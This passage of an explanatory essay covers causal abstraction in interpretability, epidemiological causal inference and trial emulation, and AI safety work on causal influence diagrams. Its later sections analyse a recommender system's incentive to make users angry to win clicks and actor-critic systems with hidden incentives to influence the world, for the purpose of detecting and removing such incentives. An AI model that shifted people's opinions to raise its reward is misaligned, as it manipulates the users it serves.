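The most concrete version, *constructive* abstraction, sorts the detailed variables into separate groups, each of which determines one coarse variable. Some detailed variables may be left out. Total cholesterol fits this form because LDL and HDL make up one group, though it still fails the test of agreement. Spirtes's variables C and D do not fit the form, because each is defined using both positions.

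Constructive abstraction therefore favours A → B over Y → X only because the detailed model contains A and B. X and Y are mixtures of A and B, but A and B are equally mixtures of X and Y. If the detailed model had contained X and Y, the definition would have excluded A and B instead. Rubenstein and colleagues accept this kind of dependence. They write that there is no such thing as a correct model, only models that are consistent with each other, and that "It's turtles all the way down!" The online explanation suggests that the regress can stop at a model people already trust, such as one from physics or a computer program.

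### Neural networks and maps that fit anything

Neural networks provide such a stopping place, because researchers can read and change every number inside them. Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed causal abstraction as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how networks compute their answers. The detailed model is the network, and the coarse model is an algorithm the network might implement.

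Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and then adds the third. She runs it on 1, 2 and 3, and also on 4, 5 and 6. She then copies the part of the network's internal state that she thinks holds the first sum from the second run into the first. If she is right, that part now holds 9 instead of 3, and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. The share of such swaps that give the answer her proposed algorithm predicts is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

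*Parasite Features* (2026) defines the constructive version for networks as requiring one set of neurons for which the swap works for every pair of inputs. But a network may spread the first sum over many neurons, mixed with other information. Researchers therefore often apply a reversible *alignment map* to the internal state, make the swap in the new variables and convert back. Applying the map is the same kind of operation as replacing A and B with X and Y.

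In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens as these maps become more flexible. They compared maps that leave the neurons as they are, maps that rotate the space of internal states, and non-linear maps built from reversible neural networks. They proved that with no limit on the map, and under fairly weak conditions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm. They also showed that researchers can find such maps in practice, even for networks that cannot do the task.

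Roughly, this is possible because the internal state usually contains enough information to distinguish every input, and because every possible output has some internal state that leads to it. An unrestricted map can then work like a lookup table. For each swap, it can pick out a state from which the network produces the answer the algorithm requires. The first sum need not exist anywhere in the network, because the map can do the adding.

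*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that, on its own analysis, every network implements every algorithm if the map between them is unrestricted. It adds that nothing is wrong with such a match from a purely interventionist point of view. Someone with the map could control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. This is a problem for the view that causal explanation is only a matter of answering questions about interventions, because the answers here are all correct but don't explain how the network adds.

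The natural response is to restrict the map, for example to rotations. Reber objects that this restriction is a modelling choice that only human judgment can validate, so abstraction moves the subjectivity without removing it. The objection is correct about the mathematics, because the definition of abstraction doesn't favour rotations. But one reason to prefer a simple map is that it can do little of the computation itself. It is harder to say how simple the map must be, since a network could store information in a form that no rotation would reveal.

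### Tests of abstraction measures

Exact agreement is rare, so researchers need a way to measure how closely a coarse model agrees with a detailed one. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, compared more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems with well-understood explanations. The systems included a gas whose particles obey a simple law in bulk, populations of predators and prey, and the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that can be described by its transistors or by its instructions. For each system, the researchers made false explanations by altering the coarse model, the detailed model or the map between them.

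Measures of how well an explanation fits observations, compresses data or reproduces the response to inputs did not reliably separate the true explanations from the false ones. Only some causal measures did. Interchange intervention accuracy detected the faults in two of six experiments where the faults were deliberately subtle. This measure checks only the final output, so it can miss a coarse model's errors about the intermediate steps.

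Méloux and colleagues' own measure, the *causal abstraction error*, detected all six. To calculate it, one randomly picks a coarse intervention, then one of the detailed interventions that would carry it out, and measures how far the two models' results differ. The error is the average difference over many trials. For total cholesterol, one might pick a total of 200 and then randomly pick different combinations of LDL and HDL that add up to it. The error would be large because these combinations carry widely different risks.

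The measure also gives random values to the variables that an explanation leaves out. If those variables are irrelevant, this should not change the result. Versions without this step missed two of the six faults.

For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a true explanation from a false one. Rarer errors take proportionally more interventions to detect, regardless of the size of the network. In one test, a network ranked the items in a list, and the false explanation was wrong only when the first item was the smallest. For a list of ten items, this happens one time in ten, and about 25 interventions give a 95% chance of detecting the error.

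These results are good evidence that people can test a proposed abstraction by experiment, at least if they can manipulate the detailed system freely. But Méloux and colleagues constructed the correct maps by hand, and they acknowledge that their measure does not by itself rule out a map designed just to pass the test. Sorting the detailed variables into separate groups and testing the omitted ones makes such a map harder to construct, but still possible.

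A map can also satisfy the consistency requirement by being too crude. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, note that collapsing every detailed state into a single coarse state does this, because a model with only one state cannot predict the wrong one. They propose judging a coarse description by whether it improves some chosen property, such as how much information its present state gives about its next one. The result can depend on both the property and the map, and Liu and Zhang leave the choice of property to each science.

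Abstraction therefore mostly shifts the dependence on variables to the choice of the detailed model, the interventions that matter and the maps that are allowed. Together, these choices determine whether a coarse variable works. For example, a cardiologist who accepts the model with LDL and HDL, and cares about diets that change both, has to stop treating total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease.

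For neural networks, the answer depends more on the choice of map, but researchers can check that choice too. If the same kind of map also matches the algorithm to a network that cannot do the task, then a match with a network that can is no evidence of how that network works.

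## What the sciences have done with causal models

The success of causal models also depends on how researchers use them. Wide use alone would be weak evidence, as the history of path analysis in sociology shows. Explaining an old puzzle is stronger evidence, and predicting an effect before a trial measures it is stronger still.

### The birth-weight paradox

Babies whose mothers smoke weigh less on average and die more often. But in the 1960s, Jacob Yerushalmy noticed that among low-birth-weight babies, those of smokers survive better. According to *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality*, the pattern reverses at about 3,000 g, above which smokers' babies die more often. Yerushalmy inferred that birth weight changes the effect of smoking. Taken literally, this would mean smoking protects small babies.

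In 2006 Sonia Hernández-Díaz and colleagues offered a different explanation, using a causal graph that contains the path

smoking → low weight ← birth defect → death.

Low weight is a collider here. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who explains that if a smoker's baby is small, smoking is probably the reason. But if a non-smoker's baby is small, there must be another reason, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, which may be much more dangerous.

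Invented figures for 10,000 babies in each group show how this works:

| Deaths among babies | Mother doesn't smoke | Mother smokes |
|---|---|---|
| Low weight, birth defect | 40 of 200 (20%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Low weight, no defect | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| All low weight | 41 of 400 (10.3%) | 58 of 1,000 (5.8%) |
| Normal weight | 48 of 9,600 (0.5%) | 90 of 9,000 (1%) |
| All | 89 of 10,000 (0.9%) | 148 of 10,000 (1.5%) |

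Smoking harms babies with and without defects, and weight itself has no effect on survival. Yet small babies of smokers die about half as often as small babies of nonsmokers, because only a fifth of them have a defect, compared with half of the nonsmokers' small babies. A researcher who wants the total effect of smoking should use the bottom row and not adjust for birth weight.

The table shows that the paradox can arise without any benefit from smoking, but it doesn't show that birth defects are common or deadly enough to produce the real pattern. The same crossover appears when researchers compare twins with single babies, or mothers who have high blood pressure with those who don't. This gives the explanation some support, because a protective effect of smoking could not account for those cases.

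There are also rival accounts. Some epidemiologists divide deaths at each week of pregnancy by the number of fetuses still in the womb instead of the number of births that week. *Towards a unified perinatal theory* notes that this removes the crossover. De Stavola, Daniel and colleagues (2014), in *Social disadvantage and infant mortality*, treated birth weight as a rough sign of growth in the womb and analysed 160,366 births in England and Wales. In results they called very preliminary, a mother's low education raised the odds of infant death by about 23% whether they set the baby's weight to low or to normal. The debate continues in *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?*, which examines a version of the puzzle in which pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, seems to protect babies born early.

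### Treatments that change over time

Sometimes a researcher seems to need both to adjust for a variable and to leave it alone. Suppose that patients can take a drug in each of two months, and a coin toss decides who takes it in the first. After that month, 25% of those who took it have a low blood count, compared with 75% of the others. Doctors then give the drug to 80% of patients with a low count and 20% of the rest. The chance of survival depends on the count and the second month's treatment:

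| | Drug in second month | No drug in second month |
|---|---|---|
| Normal count | 90% | 80% |
| Low count | 60% | 50% |

If everyone took the drug in both months, 82.5% would survive (0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 60%). If nobody took it, 57.5% would survive (0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 50%). The full treatment therefore raises survival by 25 percentage points.

An ordinary regression gets this wrong whether or not it adjusts for the blood count. Among patients with the same count, the second month's drug adds 10 points to survival and the first month's appears to add nothing, because adjusting for the count hides the benefit that the first month's drug brings by changing the count. Without the adjustment, 73% of patients who took the drug twice survive, compared with 67% of those who never took it. This six-point difference understates the drug's effect because doctors gave the second month's drug mostly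 to sicker patients.

In 1986 the epidemiologist James Robins published a solution, the *G-formula*. For treatments a₀ and a₁, with l for the count in between and y for survival,

P(y | do(a₀), do(a₁)) = Σ P(y | a₀, l, a₁) P(l | a₀), summed over l.

The formula weights the survival rates by the blood counts that the first treatment produces, which gives the 82.5% and 57.5%. It remains correct if a hidden frailty lowers both the count and the chance of survival. In that case, the count is a collider, and a regression that includes it could show an effect of the first month's drug even if the drug did nothing. The formula requires each treatment to be as good as random given the patient's record up to that point.

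Robins derived the formula from potential outcomes. As Pearl recounts, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines derived it again from graphs in 1991, and in 1995 Pearl and Robins found a graphical test for when it applies.

### Adoption by field

Many epidemiologists seem to use causal graphs rarely, although Pearl (2020), in *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics*, describes the graphs as a second language for them. *Gaps in the usage and reporting of multiple imputation for incomplete data* examined 130 observational papers on causal questions, most of them from two leading epidemiology journals. Only 31% showed a causal graph, and only 25% explicitly stated that their aim was causal. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* examined 234 health articles from 1999 to 2017 that reported using graphs. About 62% made a graph available, and these graphs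 averaged 12 variables and 29 arrows.

Researchers who draw a graph do not always follow it. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, checked 72 graphs from four prestigious medical journals. In 39 cases, the researchers who drew the graph adjusted for different variables from those it indicated. Sometimes they lacked the data, but in 23 cases they adjusted for extra variables. Only 11 of the graphs came with citations to support the arrows, so David Freedman's complaint about unjustified assumptions still applies. Only three of the 72 graphs showed a collider. Deng and Du did not examine whether the mismatches changed any study's result.

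Economists mostly use potential outcomes. In 2010 Guido Imbens wrote that graphs had had "virtually no impact on practice in economics", in a passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Imbens on Campbell and Rubin*. Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, gives five possible reasons:

- Potential outcomes easily express assumptions such as "nobody defies their assignment".
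- They fit economic models of supply and demand, and their focus on causes that someone could manipulate suits research on policy.
- Popular methods in economics involve few variables, and economists have already worked out when these methods are valid.
- Potential outcomes make it natural to study how effects differ between people.
- Their users have also given advice on designing studies and estimating effects from limited data.

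Imbens thinks graphs often present assumptions more clearly and deserve more influence in economics than they have had. But he complains that the main books on them contain only "toy" models. Economists quickly adopted other methods from outside their field, such as comparing people just above and just below a scholarship cutoff, once they had seen convincing examples.

Pearl replies that structural models include potential outcomes, so they can express the assumption about defiance in the same symbols. He adds that even in small models, it is hard to tell which variables to adjust for without a graph. He finds "much truth" in the complaint about examples, but blames economists for rejecting graphs from the start, and compares them to Phoenicians exploring the Atlantic in leaky boats with no compass. The theorems on the two formalisms support Pearl's first point, but answering Imbens's complaint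 would take a real economic study that a graph would have corrected. Pearl says only that one must wonder how much more credible the existing studies could have been.

Social scientists adopted graphs early. According to Pearl, after a program called LISREL automated the fitting of path models in the 1970s, many users forgot that the equations were causal, and some campaigned against the words "cause and effect". He credits a textbook by Stephen Morgan and Christopher Winship with a revival.

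Causal graphs have had more success in computer science, including machine learning, where researchers use them to study how programs can learn causes from data. Pearl (2023), in *Causal Inference (CI)*, counted over 10,200 citations to work on causal inference in 2022 and welcomed the growing debate over whether fitting data could ever be enough for causal reasoning. Technology companies often avoid the problem by running experiments. Imbens quotes a report that 13 organizations, nearly all of them technology companies, tested more than 100,000 treatments in a year.

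Researchers in both traditions have won major prizes. Pearl received the 2011 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and David Card, Joshua Angrist and Imbens shared the 2021 Nobel prize in economics.

### Predicting the results of trials

The most direct way to check an effect estimated from ordinary records is to compare it with the result of a randomized trial. Miguel Hernán and Robins recommend designing such studies around a *target trial*. Researchers first write the protocol for the trial they would like to run, including who could join, which treatments they would compare and when they would start counting outcomes. They then imitate that trial with existing data.

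The RCT-DUPLICATE project did this for 32 drug trials, using American insurance claims. Wang and Schneeweiss reported the results in 2023 in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*. For each trial, the team registered a protocol before comparing outcomes, and matched patients who started one drug with similar patients who started another, using more than 100 characteristics recorded beforehand.

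| Agreement with the trials | All 32 | 16 close imitations | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of estimated effects | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same verdict on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate within the trial's margin of error | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

These figures are encouraging, but the team chose trials that seemed easy to imitate and separated the close imitations from the others only afterwards.

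Among the 30 trials with a combined estimate from the databases, adjustment brought the estimate closer to the trial's in 21, moved it further away in eight and made no difference in one. In a trial of an osteoporosis drug, for example, the risk of a fracture with the drug was 0.59 times the risk without it. The raw records gave a ratio of 1.08, as if the drug did harm, and adjustment changed this to 0.72.

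Researchers who already know a trial's result might, even unintentionally, choose an analysis that reproduces it, so the project also made predictions for seven trials that were still running. Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) lists results for six of them, and four of the predictions fell within the trial's margin of error. The best prediction was for SOUL, a trial of the diabetes drug semaglutide. The raw records gave a ratio of 0.54 for heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, the adjusted prediction was 0.85, and the trial found 0.86. Another of the four successes was a weak test, because the trial stopped early and its margin ran from 0.59 to 2.79. One of the two misses was for COBRRA-VTE, a trial of anticoagulants. The analysis closely imitated the trial's design, but it predicted a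 risk reduction of a third, and the trial found a reduction of more than half.

Some failures came from asking a different question. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* analysed 29 of the original trials and found three features that accounted for much of the disagreement:

- Treatment began in hospital, where insurance claims do not record drugs.
- Joining the trial meant giving up an existing treatment. In one trial of inhaled drugs, 38% of patients had already been taking the full combination, so the trial partly measured the harm of stopping it.
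- The drug took a long time to work, and ordinary patients often stop taking their drugs sooner than patients in trials.

Others came from poor data or from confounding. People who get an expensive new drug may be richer than those who get a cheap old one, and insurance claims contain little information about income. The trials are also imperfect benchmarks. Two trials of the same anticoagulant in related conditions gave ratios of 0.68 and 1.12, while the records gave 0.75 and 0.67.

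Agreement is lower in a broader sample. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 106 comparisons from 49 studies. The correlation between the imitations' estimates and the trials' was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 closest imitations. In 79% of pairs, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. On average, the imitations' estimates were neither higher nor lower than the trials'. In cancer research, *Target trial emulation in oncology* found that only 9 of 21 imitations matched the trial in both estimate and statistical significance.

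Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to differences in design rather than to any basic weakness of observational data. Their evidence is limited, since the design features in their final statistical model explained only about 10% of the variation. The rest could come from chance, from features they didn't record or from hidden confounders.

Poor reporting makes such failures hard to diagnose. *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials* found that many of 200 studies left out necessary information about the trial they were imitating. The 2025 TARGET guideline therefore asks researchers to describe each part of the target trial, how they imitated it and what they assumed. It has 21 items, according to *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline*. *Raising the bar for causal inference* (Lumbard, 2025) announced that the journal *PLOS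 Medicine* would ask authors to follow the guideline.

### Graphs, potential outcomes or better design

Study design seems to explain much of the success of these predictions. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a sample of 200 observational drug studies, 70% of which had at least one avoidable bias. A common one is *immortal time*. If researchers count patients as treated from diagnosis, although treatment began months later, nobody in the treated group can die during those months, so the drug looks better than it is. Counting from the start of treatment, as in a trial, removes the error. Wang and colleagues describe a Swedish study that agreed with a trial when the researchers imitated the trial's design, but gave the opposite answer when they analysed the same question in the traditional way.

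The habit of treating an observational study as an imperfect experiment comes from the potential outcomes framework, and so does one of the main tools, the *propensity score*. This is the probability that a patient gets the treatment, given all the characteristics researchers want to match on. In 1983 Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved that researchers can match patients on this score alone instead of on every characteristic separately. RCT-DUPLICATE relied on this result.

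The contribution of graphs is harder to measure. Wang and Schneeweiss describe adjusting for risk factors that were associated with the choice of drug, a rule that needs no graph. The rule resembles the definition of confounding that does not distinguish stone size from infection, but they used only characteristics recorded before treatment, which the treatment could not have caused. Their success therefore supports the adjustment formula, which both traditions share, but not the do-calculus. Graphs have done more to explain errors, as in the birth weight example. *More on Pearl's and Rubin's frameworks for causal inference*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, similarly describes potential outcomes as successful in cases such as the complier method but awkward for variables between treatment and outcome, where many people have found graphs helpful. None of these projects ran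 a fair test, which would give the same records to teams with and without graphs and compare their answers with the results of a trial.

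## Agency and incentives described with causal diagrams

A causal graph can predict the effects of an intervention. To predict whether an agent would intervene, the graph must also show what the agent can choose, what it knows when it chooses and what it is trying to achieve. AI safety researchers add this information with causal influence diagrams, which they use to ask, for example, whether a system that recommends posts would gain by changing its users' opinions.

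Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turned them to a different purpose, which was to predict the behaviour of machine-learning systems trained to maximize some objective. Their diagrams have three kinds of node:

- *decisions*, which the agent chooses,
- *utilities*, whose expected total the agent tries to maximize, and
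- *chance* variables, which cover everything else.

An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. The other arrows mean "direct cause", as usual. Every variable except the decision has an equation. The agent supplies the missing one by adopting a *policy*, a rule for choosing what to do based on what it observes. The diagram then becomes an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and counterfactuals keep their usual meaning.

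### Four incentives

One of Everitt and colleagues' examples is a university that uses a program to predict applicants' grades. The program's decision is the predicted grade and its utility is accuracy:

race → high school → education → grade → accuracy ← predicted grade.

The program sees each applicant's high school and gender, so both also have arrows to the predicted grade. Gender affects nothing else.

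The analysis distinguishes four incentives that can attach to a variable X:

- X has *value of information* if the agent could achieve a higher expected utility by observing X before it decides.
- X has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to X, so that changing X would sometimes change the decision.
- X has *value of control* if the agent could achieve a higher expected utility by also choosing how X is set.
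- X has an *instrumental control incentive* if, under every optimal policy, the decision affects expected utility by way of X.

Each has a test that uses only the graph, though two of the tests require pruning the graph first. Pruning removes the arrows to the decision from useless observations. An observation is useless if it is d-separated from the utility given the decision and the other observations. In the example, pruning removes the arrow from gender to the decision.

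| Incentive | The graph allows it for X if and only if |
|---|---|
| Value of information | X is not an effect of the decision, and X would not be a useless observation if one added an arrow from X to the decision |
| Response incentive | the pruned graph has a directed path from X to the decision |
| Value of control | the pruned graph has a directed path from X to the utility |
| Instrumental control incentive | the graph has a directed path from the decision through X to the utility |

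A variable can have one incentive without another. Race has no value of information, because it does not help predict the grade once the high school is given. Yet race has a response incentive, because it influences which school an applicant attended and the program uses the school to make its prediction. The university can remove this incentive by hiding the school from the program, but the program then has no useful information left and its predictions become less accurate. Hiding the school also gives race value of information, so if a proxy for race later became available, the program would use it.

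The students' grades have value of control, because the program could predict them perfectly if it could make them all the same. But the program has no instrumental control incentive on the grades, because its prediction does not affect them.

Everitt and colleagues proved that all four tests are sound and complete for diagrams with a single decision. Soundness means that if a graph fails a test, no system with that graph has the corresponding incentive. Completeness means that if a graph passes, at least one system with that graph has the incentive. A particular system whose graph passes may therefore have the incentive or may not, and the tests do not measure how strong an incentive is. The restriction to one decision is less limiting than it looks, because one can treat the choice of a policy for a long task as a single decision.

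### A system that recommends posts

Suppose that a system observes a model of each user's opinions and chooses posts to win clicks. The diagram contains the paths

original opinions → user model → posts → clicks,
posts → later opinions → clicks,

and an arrow from original to later opinions. The second path runs from the decision through later opinions to the utility, so the graph allows an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

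Invented figures show how the incentive works. All users start out moderate, and moderate users click on 50% of calm posts and 40% of angry ones. Calm posts change nobody's opinions. Angry posts make half the users angry, and angry users click on 80% of angry posts. If the system counts clicks after opinions have had time to change, calm posts get a click rate of 50% and angry posts get

½ × 40% + ½ × 80% = 60%.

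The optimal policy is to show angry posts. To check whether the system has an incentive to change people's opinions, we can suppose that it still shows angry posts but opinions stay as calm posts would have left them. The click rate then falls from 60% to 40%, so angry posts are optimal only because they change people's opinions.

Formally, let U be the utility, X the variable and X_d the value X would take under decision d. The instrumental control incentive exists if, for some d and every optimal policy,

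E[U with X set to X_d | observations] ≠ E[U | observations].

In the example, d is showing calm posts, the left side is 40% and the right side is 60%.

To break the path, the designers have to remove one of its two arrows. The arrow from posts to opinions describes how people react to what they read, so the designers cannot remove it. But they choose the reward, so they can remove the arrow from later opinions to the utility. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for *predicted* clicks, which a separately trained model calculates from the user's original opinions. The predicted click rate is 40% for angry posts and 50% for calm posts, so the system shows calm posts. The real click rate then drops from 60% to 50%.

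The change removes the system's incentive to influence opinions, but the system can still change them as a side effect. If moderate users clicked on 55% of angry posts, the redesigned system would still show angry posts, and half the users would become angry.

### A causal definition of an agent

To apply the tests, one must already know which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, proposed a way to find this out by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

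Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D). Because of some ice, it slips in the opposite direction 25% of the time, so its choice only partly determines its position (X). Its utility (U) is 1 if it finds the cheese, which is on the right with probability 0.9. If it chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

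and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3.

Kenton and colleagues give each variable a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how the variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of X is the chance of slipping, the mechanism of U is the chance that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and sees whether the others change. If she usually puts the cheese on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slips 75% of the time, a mouse that knows this will choose left. Arrows therefore run from both mechanisms to the decision rule. She has to keep each change in place for many rounds so that the mouse can learn about it and adapt.

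Causal models usually assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were. An agent's decision rule violates this assumption, and the procedure uses the violation to detect agents. It labels V a decision and W a utility if the mechanism of V responds to the mechanism of W in a particular way:

- V's mechanism still responds when W no longer affects any other variable, and
- V's mechanism stops responding when V no longer affects any other variable.

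The first condition identifies what the agent values for its own sake, and the second requires that the agent adapt because of what its choice will bring about. Getting the cheese (U) meets both. U affects no other variable, so cutting its effects changes nothing, and if the mouse's choice had no effect on its position, it would have no reason to adapt to where the cheese is. The mouse's position (X) fails the first condition because the mouse would ignore the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese. D is therefore a decision, U a utility and X a chance variable.

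Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. The two most demanding are that agents respond optimally to every change of mechanism and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. Another assumption fails when two agents share a utility, so if a robot helps a human achieve the human's goal, the procedure counts them as one agent. The labels also depend on which variables the model includes. If the model omits the cheese, for example, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the utility.

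Under this definition, an existing thermostat is not an agent, because it would go on working as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same is true of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process would produce a different policy in a different world, but the finished policy generally would not adapt. A language model is a harder case, because its weights stay fixed after training but it can adapt to a change described in its instructions.

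### When the diagram is wrong

Mechanism variables also exposed a flaw in the proposal for recommending posts. The designers might train the click predictor on records of past users, many of whom clicked after angry posts had already changed their opinions. In the example, the predictor would then give angry posts 60% rather than 40%, and the system would show them. The influence diagram looks the same whether the designers avoid this mistake or not. The mechanism diagram differs, because it contains the path

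how opinions respond to posts → how predicted clicks depend on posts → the system's policy.

Kenton and colleagues concluded that one can trust the graphical tests only if no mechanism except a decision rule depends on other mechanisms.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a similar problem in 2019. In some reinforcement-learning systems, a "critic" predicts the reward for each action and an "actor" takes the action with the highest predicted reward. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent implies that the system has no incentive to influence the world, since the critic's utility is the accuracy of its predictions. Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies the actor as a second agent. Tests for a single agent do not apply to the two-agent diagram, but a coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent shows the expected incentive to influence the world. Daphne Koller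 and Brian Milch introduced influence diagrams for several agents in 2003, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes later versions that combine them with structural causal models.

Researchers still mostly draw the diagrams by hand. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalize the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language model draws a diagram of its own task before it acts and revises the diagram as it works. People can inspect the model's reasoning this way, but any arrow the model omits will also be missing from the safety analysis.

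### What robust agents must have learned

An agent with a causal model can work out the best decision after a change in the world. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a converse: an agent that decides well after enough different changes must have learned a causal model.

Suppose a forecaster without instruments gets a point for correctly predicting whether there will be a storm. Storms occur on 20% of days, so she always predicts no storm. If a machine produces a storm on a random fraction r of days and leaves the weather alone on the others, the chance of a storm becomes r + 0.2(1 − r), which reaches ½ when r = 3/8. A perfect forecaster who knows about the machine will start predicting storms at that point. An observer who sees her switch can calculate the 20% without weather records.

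The observer can also discover causes this way. If someone keeps the air pressure low and the forecaster now switches at r = 1/6, storms must have a 40% chance under low pressure, since 1/6 + 5/6 × 0.4 = ½. If someone instead holds down the needle of a barometer and she still switches at 3/8, the needle does not affect storms. Richens and Everitt's proof extends this method to every variable that influences the utility, including those the agent cannot observe. The post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* describes this as working backwards from the utility to its direct causes, then to their causes, and so on.

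The theorem assumes that

- the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility,
- at least some changes in the environment alter the best decision,
- the model includes all common causes, and
- the agent decides optimally after every *local* change and every random mixture of such changes, where a local change sets or shifts a variable without regard to the others.

The result then holds for almost all diagrams. The exceptions are coincidences, such as a variable that affects how much the utility varies but not its average. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the observer recovers an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links.

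"Learned a causal model" means here only that the agent's decisions under all these changes contain the same information as the model. The theorem does not imply that anyone could find a causal graph inside the agent. No real agent comes close to deciding optimally after every local change, as the theorem requires, but Richens and Everitt expect less robust agents to have learned part of the model. The causal hierarchy theorem shows that passive observation almost never determines the effects of interventions. Together, the two theorems imply that an agent usually cannot become this robust from observation alone and also needs experiments or correct causal assumptions.

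### Later theorems

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removed the assumption that decisions do not affect the environment, so its result covers agents such as a factory robot that moves around and uses tools.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. An observer can tell a robot to push a door n times and achieve one of two results: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. The robot has to commit itself to one result by its first action. If it is good at achieving goals, it will choose the likelier one, and the value of k at which its choice changes indicates how often the door opens. Let δ be the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. The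 error in the estimate P̂ of a probability P is then at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a perfect agent and a door that opens half the time, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals with 51 steps, and at most 0.01 if it can handle goals with 5,001. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, even its optimal behaviour puts no useful limits on the probabilities.

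This theorem assumed that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) dropped both assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) required agents to do well only on average over a set of goals. If choosing an action amounts to intervening, the choices of an agent that does well on average must encode approximately what each action would do, which is knowledge at the second level of Pearl's ladder. Even a perfect agent's choices do not encode the third level, which covers counterfactuals about what a different action would have done on the same occasion.

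All these theorems take the agent's goal as given and show what can be inferred about the agent's knowledge of the world. Finding out whether a system has a goal is a different problem.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer and requires someone to label the mechanisms by hand. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes that a system is goal-directed to the extent that a goal helps to predict its behaviour.

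Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The hypothesis that the mouse pursues cheese yields a range of predictions, from random movement to perfect pursuit, and the best fit gives an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese. A prediction's score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The best prediction scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, while a coin toss scores ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. It would be 0.69 if the mouse always went towards the cheese. A system's goal-directedness is always zero for a goal it cannot affect.

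The result depends heavily on which goals one considers. Any system that never acts at random is maximally goal-directed towards performing the actions it performs, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would be pointless. The measure also uses only behaviour in ordinary conditions, so it cannot distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants whatever is yellow if everything yellow in its world is cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* might help.

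A capable system can look more goal-directed than a weak one simply because it succeeds more often. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore asked how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

They tested eight language models on building towers from blocks whose heights the models could measure only roughly. They measured each model's skill at the separate steps, then calculated how well it should do on the whole task. Most models did worse than calculated, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of the task. Encouraging prompts helped only a little. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores may not hold for current ones. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation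 of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds probes of a model's internal states to such behavioural tests.

### Experiments on the incentives of language models

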